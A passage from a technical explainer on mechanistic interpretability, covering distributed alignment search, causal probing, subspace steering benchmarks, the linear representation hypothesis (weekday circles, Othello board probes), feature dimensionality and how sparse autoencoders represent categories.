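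DAS can also find a subspace that doesn't encode the intended variable, even when swapping it gives the right outputs. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, the researchers looked for a yes-or-no variable for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Swapping 64 dimensions at layer 9 gave 100% accuracy. But the researchers could split the learned subspaces almost perfectly into one part for the first word and another for the second. The swap had transferred information about both words, from which the later layers could compute the relation, so 64 is not a measurement of the relation's dimension.

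DAS takes the size of the subspace as an input, so finding the smallest subspace that works means repeating the search at many sizes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the subspace. It gives each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1, trained by gradient descent, that controls how much of the second prompt's value is swapped in.

A successful swap shows that changing the subspace is enough to change the answer. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may hold a second copy of the day outside the subspace that still supports the original answer. Swapping part of one activation vector into another can also create a vector that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem.

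### How much information fits in k − 1 dimensions?

Causal probing fixes the number of dimensions in advance and measures how much of the feature they hold. Guerner and colleagues give a concept with k values a subspace of k − 1 dimensions. By contrast, *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) defines a concept's subspace as the span of some set of vectors, which the estimation method has to find.

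Guerner and colleagues split each activation vector into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. They then combine the inside part from one text with the outside part from another. This breaks accidental links, such as a verb that occurs only in the plural, so that the choice of verb no longer reveals its number. From the model's word probabilities for these recombined vectors, they calculate four ratios, each of which should ideally be 1:

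| Ratio | What it measures | Verb number, GPT-2 large | Verb number, Llama 2 | French gender, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Share of the concept's information missing from the outside part | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Encapsulation | Share of the concept's information present in the inside part | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | Share of other information missing from the inside part | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
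| Stability | Share of other information present in the outside part | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The single dimension for verb number therefore holds only about half the information, and about a quarter remains outside it. This could mean that the model encodes number nonlinearly, or that the method found a slightly wrong direction because number is correlated with other properties, but Guerner and colleagues could not tell which.

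Half of the information was still enough to control verb forms as described earlier. The models favored the requested form almost as reliably as they had favored the correct form before the intervention. So a subspace can be large enough for steering without containing everything the model represents about the feature.

Every concept in the experiments was binary and had one dimension, so the experiments do not test k − 1 for larger categories. The researchers gave number and gender a third value for words where the concept does not apply, but left it out when finding the subspace. They did the same with four kinds of opinion in restaurant reviews, where encapsulation ranged from 0.09 to 0.97.

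### Sampling from a subspace

MAxBench, a benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues, covers larger categories: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It compares ten methods at one layer in each of four models. Two methods produce a single direction through the origin. Five produce an affine subspace, using principal components, factor analysis, a linear probe, a low-rank probe, or the differences between all pairs of class means. The other three use SAE latents, a mixture of Gaussians, or a spline, which is a smooth curve through the class means.

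The researchers tried subspaces of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. To test each subspace, they drew random coordinates q from a normal distribution and computed the point s = Lq + b, where b is the average activation vector for the category. While the model answered an unrelated instruction, they replaced its activation vector h with (1 − α)h + αs, reducing α as the answer went on. They used 30 points for each of five instructions, which gave 150 answers.

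Another language model judged the answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four scores described earlier (for mentioning the category, covering different values, fluency and following the instruction), so one low score can lower it sharply. The table gives the average over the six categories, using the best number of dimensions for each method and category, which slightly favours methods tested with several numbers of dimensions.

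| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction, difference in means | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Single direction, trained for steering | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| SAE latents | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Mixture of Gaussian clouds | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Five affine methods | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
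| Random points around the mean, no subspace | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The affine methods beat both single directions in every model, but by varying amounts. In Llama, the best affine method beats the better direction by only 0.13, while their scores have standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.33.

In Gemma-3-1B, the affine subspaces mainly made the category appear more reliably and added little to the range of values. The best affine method scored 1.64 for mentioning the category, compared with 0.63 for the better single direction. Their scores for covering different values were much closer, at 1.53 and 1.42. Random points around the mean, which used no subspace, also scored 1.53 for coverage.

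This fits the earlier finding that the offset b matters more than the number of dimensions. Setting b to zero while keeping the same directions lowered scores in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, a line through the right centre did nearly as well as a 16-dimensional subspace, though some categories gained slightly from larger subspaces.

Prompting means asking the model to talk about the category. It worked better than every other method in the three larger models and did poorly only in Gemma-3-1B, where it rarely got the model to mention the category.

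### Does a curve work better for days?

Appapogu and colleagues tested the spline only on days. They fitted a closed curve through the seven class means and drew points evenly along it. The table compares the spline with the affine methods, whose training data always left out some of the days.

| Method, days only | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline, all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
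| Spline, some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Five affine methods | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Appapogu and colleagues conclude that the spline performs best overall on days of the week when it has all seven. But in Llama it scored below every affine method, and in Qwen its lead over them was only 0.01. When the spline also had missing days, it tied with the best affine method in Gemma-3-27B and scored below all five in the other two models. Its advantage may therefore come from having data for every day rather than from following a curve.

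### Why a flat curve does not mean a low dimension

The test does not check for particular values, so its similar scores across subspace sizes do not show that each category needs only one or two dimensions. Points near the centre of the days can make the model write about days in general, and chance or the instruction can then determine which day it names. The dimensions that distinguish Tuesday from Wednesday may therefore add nothing to the score even if the model relies on them.

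The sampling also puts larger subspaces at a disadvantage. If each of r coordinates has a standard deviation of σ, a point typically lies σ√r from the centre. Appapogu and colleagues therefore chose σ separately for each size, to keep the sampled vectors within the range of lengths that the model normally produces. Keeping the typical distance the same with 16 dimensions as with one means reducing σ to a quarter, so the samples move less along each dimension.

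Random points are also less likely to land near a real value when there are more dimensions. A random direction in the subspace containing the days is on average 13 degrees from the nearest day if the days lie on a circle, but typically about 50 degrees away if they form a regular simplex in six dimensions. Sampling from the correct six-dimensional subspace would therefore mostly produce points between the days.

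For days of the week, the curve also stops too early. Appapogu and colleagues assumed that the subspace could not have more dimensions than the feature's seven values, so they stopped at four because the next size on their list was eight. But seven class means can span six dimensions, so the test left out the size that a simplex would need. Principal component analysis and factor analysis use individual activation vectors, which can vary in many more dimensions than the class means.

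A control with unrelated nouns, such as "bird", "king" and "rain", gave mixed results. In Gemma-3-1B and Llama, the nouns scored low but improved as the subspace grew, as the researchers had expected for words with little in common. But in Gemma-3-27B, some real categories scored lower than the unrelated nouns.

A researcher could test this more directly by trying to make the model name a particular day. For each number of dimensions from one to six, they could move the activations to each day's position in turn and check whether the model names that day. If the success rate on new prompts stopped rising at two dimensions, that would be much better evidence that two are enough to control the day.

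## Do features with several dimensions contradict the linear representation hypothesis?

Researchers have used the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims. Some use it to mean that many features have directions, and others that all features do. Some add that every feature has only one dimension, or that the contributions of different features add together. Arranging the weekdays in a circle takes two dimensions, so it counts against the claim that every feature has only one, but it is compatible with the other claims.

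### From word arithmetic to a formula

The hypothesis grew out of work on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adding the result to the vector for "king" gives a vector close to "queen", which suggests that a direction in the vector space represents gender. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) credits Tomas Mikolov and colleagues with introducing the general hypothesis in 2013.

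In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic wrote the hypothesis as a formula. Each feature i has a fixed vector wᵢ and a strength xᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …. A feature in this formula can vary only in strength. The day of the week would have to be either one feature with seven strengths, which puts the days on a line, or seven separate features.

Engels and colleagues originally titled the paper that presented the weekday circle "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah replied that the 2022 formula had merged the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers linear behaviour much more important. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability methods need only small changes, but if features don't behave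 linearly, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

Engels and colleagues agreed and changed "Linear" in their title to "One-Dimensionally Linear". They now describe the circle as linear in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and say they dispute only the claim that every representation lies along a line. Their revised formula replaces each term xᵢwᵢ with Vᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ is a list of r coordinates and Vᵢ is a matrix with r columns. When r is 1, this is the same as the 2022 formula.

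### What addition and scaling require

Olah defines linear behaviour by two conditions, composition as addition and intensity as scaling. The first means that a network represents several features together by adding their vectors. A feature with several dimensions can meet this condition if its subspace is perpendicular, or nearly so, to those of other features. Olah notes that this is sufficient but not strictly necessary.

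The weekday circle nearly meets this condition. In the web text that Gupta and colleagues studied, context mostly shifted the representations of all seven days by the same vector, as expected if features combine by addition.

Intensity as scaling means that multiplying a feature's vector by a positive number changes the feature's strength but not its meaning. Each value must therefore have its own ray from the point that represents the feature's absence. Values arranged on a circle around that point meet this condition.

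A one-dimensional feature can fail Olah's definition while a two-dimensional one satisfies it. Suppose Monday to Sunday lie at 1 to 7 on a line, and zero means that no day is present. Doubling the vector for Tuesday then gives the vector for Thursday. If every day also has a second coordinate of 1, doubling Tuesday's vector (2, 1) gives (4, 2), which is still on Tuesday's ray, while Thursday is at (4, 1). The class means vary along only one dimension in both cases, but in the second the offset gives each day its own direction from zero.

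It is less obvious what a stronger Tuesday would be. It might be a more certain one, since Gupta and colleagues found that activation vectors moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence made the day less certain. The cone that Engels and colleagues saw in GPT-2 also looks like a set of rays, but their method makes this shape likely. They rebuilt the activation vectors by adding up SAE latents, whose strengths are never negative, and such sums always lie within a cone.

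### Is the circle one feature or seven?

The 2022 formula can also produce a circle if we treat each day as a separate feature with a strength of 0 or 1 and place the seven vectors around the circle. However, the usual account of superposition also requires the vectors of different features to be nearly perpendicular. On the circle, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. The circle therefore contradicts the claim that features are one-dimensional and also have nearly perpendicular vectors, but we can keep either assumption if we drop the other.

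Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show how one-dimensional features can form a circle in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia text and trained a small network to compress this list into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. Each word had one vector, and the network represented a passage by adding the vectors of its words. The vectors for the twelve months nevertheless formed a circle in their top two principal components.

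The reason lies in how the network reconstructs a word. Its estimate for word i is

ReLU(|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ),

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 otherwise, the sum runs over all the other words, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Researchers usually treat the sum over other words as noise. But if December and Christmas tend to appear together, a positive dot product between their vectors helps the network reconstruct both. Months that share seasonal words therefore get similar vectors.

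In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs of opposite vectors and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The circle in this experiment was a way to fit twelve features into fewer than six dimensions, so finding a circle in a language model doesn't establish that the model treats the category as a single unit.

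Olah suggests using continuity to decide whether to speak of one feature with several dimensions or a collection of one-dimensional features. If midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday in the representation, the first description is more natural. By this test, the weekday circle looks more like seven related features, because Gupta and colleagues found that the model stored the time of day almost entirely outside the circle's plane. The curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better candidate for a single feature with several dimensions.

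### Why two values prove so little

Much of the evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from yes-or-no features, such as whether a statement is true. But two class means always lie on a line, even if the labels are random. If "the feature has a direction" only means that the two class means differ, it is almost always true. Four stronger claims could turn out to be false.

One claim is that a feature's direction stays the same across contexts. To test this, a researcher can compute the difference between the class means separately for news articles and for fiction, and compare the two vectors. Unrelated directions in a large model are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.5 would be strong evidence of a shared direction.

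The mean activations for the two values should also be far apart compared with the spread around each mean. Suppose the activations for each value follow a normal distribution along the direction, and we classify them with a threshold halfway between the means. The error rate is 31% if the means are one standard deviation apart and 2.3% if they are four standard deviations apart.

Even perfect separation may not be enough for later layers. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that a hyperplane can separate from features that a linear readout can recover with a small error on every input. Suppose the readouts for two features can take any value from −10 to 10, and a positive value means the feature is present. No linear readout of these two numbers can detect when both features are present, because the points (10, −1) and (−1, 10) each have only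 one feature, but the point halfway between them, (4.5, 4.5), has both. If each readout stays within 0.2 of 1 when its feature is present and within 0.2 of 0 when it is absent, their sum exceeds 1.5 only when both are present.

A third claim is that the feature's contribution adds to those of other features. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) measures this with an R² score, which is 1 if the representation is exactly a sum of one part for each concept. A high score can be misleading when the features have only two values. If the four combinations of two such features form a regular tetrahedron, the interaction between the features is as large as the effect of each feature alone, yet a sum still explains two thirds of the variance. If the 84 combinations of day of the week and month were also all equally far apart, a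 sum would explain 17/83 of the variance, or about 20%.

Finally, the direction should have a causal effect. Adding the vector during a run should change the output as the feature would, and adding a random vector of the same length should not have the same effect. None of the four claims follows from the fact that two points determine a line, so each one tests the hypothesis for a binary feature.

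### The Othello board

Experiments on the board game Othello show how much the result can depend on the labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer with 512-dimensional activation vectors on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves such as "A4" and learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

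Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, while small nonlinear networks reduced the error to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda and colleagues used the same network but labelled each square relative to the player whose turn it was. Each square still had three possible values, but linear probes now worked almost perfectly.

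| Labels | Type of probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy for the relative labels, up to 99.5%, and finds that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer network.

The difference arises because a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of its ownership and the player to move. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn. Suppose the network stores ownership on one axis, with +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and the player to move on another, with +1 for Black and −1 for White. Black discs are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). If all four cases are equally common, the means for black and white coincide, so the means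 for black, white and empty span only one dimension, while those for mine, yours and empty span two.

This arrangement also predicts the accuracy of linear probes for colours, which can separate empty squares from occupied ones but do no better than chance on the colour of a disc. About 53% of the squares in the test data were empty, so the expected accuracy is 53% plus half of the other 47%, or about 76%. This is close to the 75.0% in the table and slightly below the 79.6% that Li and colleagues' best linear probe reached.

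The colour labels fail the test of a constant direction because the vector that points from white to black on Black's turn points the opposite way on White's turn. The relative labels also pass the causal test. Nanda and colleagues changed a square from yours to mine by adding a vector to the activations at each layer, then counted the moves that the network wrongly included or left out according to the changed board. The average was 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear method. When they made an occupied square empty, the average was 0.02.

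This result raises the worry that researchers could explain away any failure of the hypothesis by choosing new labels. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity for a network that computes gravity. In Othello, the relative labels have independent support, because the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Without a reason like this, a linear probe that works only after relabelling is much weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

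### A code based on size

A plain sum of feature vectors can't represent which feature plays which role. If a model adds one vector for Monday and one for Tuesday, "the meeting moved from Monday to Tuesday" and "the meeting moved from Tuesday to Monday" give the same sum. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the feature-vector account is incomplete until researchers understand how networks represent such relationships. A network could give each role its own subspace, but another solution doesn't fit the linear representation hypothesis.

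Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order (*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, 2024). Each network had to hold the whole sequence in one activation vector. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 dimensions, used the same direction for a symbol wherever it appeared and encoded its position in the length of the symbol's vector.

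For example, suppose there are two symbols, a and b, and the second position has a tenth of the weight of the first. The activation vector for "ab" is the vector for a plus a tenth of the vector for b. All four two-symbol sequences lie on a line, and we can locate each one by how much of the vector for a it contains.

| Sequence | Amount of a | Is the first symbol a? | Is the second symbol a? |
|---|---|---|---|
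| aa | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| ab | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| ba | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| bb | 0 | No | No |

A threshold of 0.5 identifies the first symbol, but no single threshold identifies the second, because its value alternates along the line. The network instead outputs the first symbol, receives it back as input and subtracts its vector, which leaves the second symbol as the largest part of the remainder. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

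In this example, the second symbol passes three of the four tests for a binary feature. Changing it from b to a always adds 0.1 in the same direction, adds to the first symbol's contribution, and alters the output. It fails the fourth test because the class means, 0.6 and 0.5, are only 0.1 apart, while the points for each value lie 0.5 from their mean. The code satisfies composition as addition but breaks intensity as scaling, because multiplying the vector for an a in second position by ten gives the vector for an a in first position.

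To find out which code each network used, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace symbols in the stored sequence. They used a form of distributed alignment search to look for a separate subspace for each position, and then for each pair of neighbouring symbols. They also added the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled for the position. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

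| Dimensions of the activation vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The scaled vectors also work in the largest networks, which do have a separate subspace for each position, so their success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The failure to find working subspaces in the small networks is more informative. It probably wasn't caused by the search method, which did find them in networks of similar size that didn't receive their own outputs back as input.

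The onion code saves space because the network needs only 30 distinguishable directions instead of 270, one for each combination of symbol and position. But it works only if the network reads the sequence in order, and the larger networks didn't need it. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn similar codes when they have to store many features in limited space, but they didn't test this.

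### Do linear connections force linear features?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the design of transformers leaves little room for such exceptions. Attention, which moves information between tokens, multiplies the activation vectors it passes on by fixed matrices, and the final layer also computes token scores with a matrix. According to their central theorem, any feature that a model decodes through such a linear step must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context.

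A linear readout with weights w depends on the activation vector h only through the product w·h. If two contexts must give the same result, their activation vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The component that affects the readout therefore always lies along w.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the theorem assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature. The direction in the theorem is also that of the readout weights, which may differ from the direction in which the feature moves the activations.

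Transformers also have nonlinear layers between the attention steps that can use features no linear readout recovers. Such a layer could compute the colour of an Othello disc from its owner and the player to move. The theorem therefore applies to what linear steps read and does not constrain how the model stores information for its nonlinear layers.

An experiment by Saurez and colleagues illustrates this limit. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. Guessing among the 97 answers would give about 1%. With some random starting weights, the model arranged the numbers in circles, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. These results support the idea that linear readouts encourage linear features,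 but they also show that a transformer can work without linear features when the next step is nonlinear.

The researchers also tested whether a feature keeps its direction when the wording changes. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared the activation vector for a word such as "France" with the vectors for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 91.5% of the attention heads (the separate units that make up attention), the vectors for countries were more similar for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. This was true of 97.6% of heads for animals, 89.6% for emotions and 86.0% for cartoon characters. The vectors for a word and its descriptions therefore usually share something, but matching pairs can be more similar than mismatched ones without pointing in the same direction.

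In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questions the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent all or nearly all of their features as directions. He considers the weak form, that they represent some features this way, well supported. Smith argues that finding more linear features does little to support the strong form, because the examples that fit it may not be typical of how networks handle information. Csordás and colleagues warn that interpretability research is converging on methods that can find only linear features.

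Smith also doubts that all of a network's knowledge has to be stored as features. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched through thousands of later positions. Its choice appears somewhere in its memory, but perhaps no variable represents the reasons for it. Smith calls such knowledge tacit, a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The theorem of Saurez and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it describes only features that a linear step reads. Allowing features to have several dimensions doesn't answer the objection either.

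The Othello network may contain a small example. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network uses simpler rules when few squares are left, though these rules could also rely on linear features, such as which squares are empty. Changing the network's representation of the board along its linear directions still changed the predicted moves late in the game, so the network seems to use the board alongside any simpler rules.

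## Does each value of a category have a direction of its own?

The vectors for a category's values can't be independent when measured from the category's centre, though researchers often speak of "the Monday direction" or "the mammal direction" as if each could be read or changed separately. Let m be the centroid, the unweighted average of the class means m₁ to mₖ. The vectors m₁ − m to mₖ − m add up to zero, so each is minus the sum of the others. For the days of the week, the other six vectors determine Sunday's, and adding all seven in equal amounts to an activation vector leaves it unchanged. If the days lie on a circle, any two of the vectors span the plane, so the other five are combinations of them.

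Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that three features at the corners of a triangle centred on the origin cancel out when all are present at equal strength, giving the same activation vector as when none is present. Only one value of a category is present at a time, so this collision doesn't arise when the value is known. But if a model represented uncertainty by adding the seven day vectors in proportion to their probabilities, complete uncertainty about the day would give the same vector as no day being mentioned.

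The offset removes this problem. It can give the linear span of the class means one more dimension than their affine hull, so the seven days can have seven independent directions when measured from the origin, but at most six when measured from the centroid.

### Several vectors with one name

"The direction of a value" can mean the vector to its class mean from the origin, from the centroid of all the class means or from a rival's mean. It can also mean the weights of a readout that favours the value over all its rivals equally. These directions can differ widely when the class means form a lopsided triangle. For example, class means at A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 1) have their centroid at (4/3, 1/3).

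The readout that gives B and C the same score must have weights perpendicular to the line between them, which has direction (4, −1). Its weights are therefore proportional to (−1, −4). Using (−1, −4) itself, A scores 0 and B and C each score −4.

| Meaning of "the direction of A" | Vector | Angle from the centroid-to-A vector |
|---|---|---|
| From the centroid to A | (−4/3, −1/3) | 0° |
| From B to A | (−4, 0) | 14° |
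| Readout that scores B and C equally | (−1, −4) | 62° |
| From C to A | (0, −1) | 76° |

The table has no row for the origin because A is at the origin in this example. If the three means all had a third coordinate of 10 instead, their directions from the origin would be at most 23 degrees apart, because most of each vector would be the shared offset. All these angles also depend on the choice of inner product.

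On a regular simplex, the centroid vector and the equal readout for a value have the same direction, because the vector from the centroid to that value is perpendicular to the difference between any two of the other values. The vector from a single other value to that value has a different direction, 40 degrees away when there are seven values. On a circle of seven days, no day has an equal readout, because the other six points would have to lie on a straight line.

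### Detection, steering and erasure

The equal readout suits detection. Along a unit vector from the centroid to A, the score for A exceeds the score for B by 3.88 but the score for C by only 0.24. Along the equal readout, A leads both by 0.97. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 disturbs every direction, and we put the threshold halfway between A and its closest rival. The centroid vector then misses about 27% of the examples of A, and the readout less than 1%. (If the noise is larger in some directions than in others, we should rescale the space first, as in discriminant analysis.)

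That readout works poorly for steering. If we start at B and move along (−1, −4), we stay closer to B than to A until we reach (2, −8), which is more than 8 units from both, while the triangle's longest side is 4.1 units. Adding the vector from B to A gives exactly A, but only for inputs that start at B. Adding the centroid-to-A vector to B gives about (2.7, −0.3), which is still closer to B than to A. When the starting value is unknown, it is better to replace the activation vector's position within the plane with A's position, which works from any start.

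The output layer is an exception, because there the three points can be the unembedding vectors of three tokens, and adding a vector to the activations changes each token's score by a dot product. Adding (−1, −4) raises A's score by 4 relative to both B's and C's, and doesn't change the difference between B's and C's scores. Park and colleagues' definition of a feature's vector requires this. Adding (−4, −1), which points from the centroid to A, raises A's score by 16 relative to B's but by 1 relative to C's, so it also makes C much more likely than B.

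Which direction we should erase depends on what we want to hide. To hide only whether the value is A, we should delete the component along the centroid vector. This moves A to the midpoint between B and C, so if B and C are equally common, A and not-A have the same mean. *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor with a convex loss can then beat a constant guess. Deleting the equal readout instead leaves A at 0, B at 3.88 and C at −0.24 on the remaining axis. B and C then average 1.82, and a new probe can use the difference between this average and 0 to help detect A. Deleting the component along the vector from B to A merges those two values but leaves C separate. To hide the whole category, we have to delete both dimensions.

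### A fraction of a dimension each

If k vectors share fewer than k dimensions, we can ask how much of a dimension each one gets. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the feature's vector, ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator measures how much all the features together use its direction. A vector perpendicular to all the others has D = 1, and two opposite vectors of equal length have D = ½ each.

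For unit vectors, D is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines. On a regular simplex, a value has a cosine of 1 with itself and −1/(k − 1) with each of the k − 1 others. The sum is 1 + 1/(k − 1) = k/(k − 1), so

D = (k − 1)/k.

On a circle, the squared cosine of an angle θ is (1 + cos 2θ)/2. When we add this up over k ≥ 3 evenly spaced values, the cosines of 2θ cancel and leave k/2, so

D = 2/k.

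Each day of the week therefore takes up 6/7 of a dimension if the seven days form a simplex, and 2/7 if they lie on a circle. These fractions add up to 6 for the simplex and 2 for the circle, the number of dimensions each shape spans.

Shi and colleagues report a proof that the dimensionalities add up to at most the number of dimensions the vectors span. The sum falls short when the vectors use some dimensions more than others. In the earlier example, the days lay on three circles of different sizes and spanned six dimensions. Each day gets 0.62 of a dimension, and the total is 4.4. This total equals the participation ratio, as it must when all the values are equivalent.

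D also depends on the offset. If the seven days form a regular simplex of radius 1, adding an offset of length 0.41 perpendicular to the simplex makes the seven vectors from the origin mutually perpendicular and raises D from 6/7 to 1. With an offset of length 1, D is 0.49, and it approaches 1/7 as the offset grows. So D describes the shape of the category only if we subtract the centroid first.

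The measure comes from experiments on small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. In one series, the networks had 400 equally important features, 30 dimensions and varying levels of sparsity. The dimensionalities clustered at ½ for antipodal pairs, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra and ⅖ for pentagons. The first three shapes are regular simplices with k = 2, 3 and 4, and the pentagon is a circular arrangement with k = 5. Different shapes often occupied perpendicular subspaces. For example, five features in three dimensions could split into a triangle and a pair, which use 3 × ⅔ + 2 × ½ = 3 dimensions.

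The features in those networks were independent, so they weren't the values of a category. But *Toy Models of Superposition* also gives a reason for categories to form simplices. Removing the direction (1, 1, …, 1) from n perpendicular vectors leaves a regular simplex. This removes only the total of the features' strengths, which is always 1 for a category that is always present, so the network loses no information. Experiments with anti-correlated features are consistent with this. When such features have to share dimensions, they tend to share them with each other and to point in opposite directions.

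Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with 12 dimensions on two groups of 20 features, where features in the same group never occurred together. In each group, exactly one feature was present 75% of the time and none otherwise. The two groups ended up in perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each. A feature therefore got at most a quarter of a dimension on average, far less than the 19/20 that a full simplex requires. The network's reconstruction still left only 5.9% of the variance unexplained.

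### How a sparse autoencoder treats a category

Sparse autoencoders have a built-in tendency to give each value its own vector. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the reconstruction of an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a fixed bias, the dᵢ are dictionary vectors of length 1, and the strengths fᵢ are the outputs of a ReLU. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths.

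Because of the ReLU, a strength can't be negative, so each latent works in only one direction. Suppose the bias sits at the centroid of a category whose k values form a simplex. The SAE then needs at least k latents to reach every corner, although k − 1 would be enough if strengths could be negative. If k − 1 independent latents could produce all k centroid vectors, those k reconstructions would add up to zero. But a sum of independent vectors with no negative strengths is zero only if every strength is zero. One latent per value is enough. Even a yes-or-no feature needs two opposite latents if the bias lies halfway between its values.

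The bias can absorb the centroid only if the category is present in every input. An SAE has one bias for all texts, and most texts don't mention a day, so the latents must also supply the offset for those that do. They could use one latent for "a day" and another for which day it is. If the offset and the simplex's radius both have length 1 and are perpendicular, the strengths of these two latents add up to 2. A single latent that points at the class mean needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when each day's latent includes the offset. Any two of the seven day latents then have a cosine of 0.42, whereas the vectors from the centroid to the class means have cosines of −0.17.

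The same penalty explains why an SAE spreads many latents around a circle. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reach every point of the plane, but a point midway between two of them needs a total strength of 2, while a latent of its own would need only 1. If seven days lie on a circle around the bias, giving each day its own latent lowers the total to 1 for every day. If the values filled the circle continuously, N evenly spaced latents would need a total strength of at most 1/cos(π/N). This maximum is 1.11 for seven latents and 1.04 for twelve, so extra latents keep lowering the penalty, but by less and less.

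An SAE can use seven latents for the days of the week whether they span two dimensions or six, so the number of latents is weak evidence of the number of dimensions. The number of latents also depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of the same 512 neurons, and describe feature splitting, where one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one. The days might share one latent in the small dictionary and have seven in the larger one.

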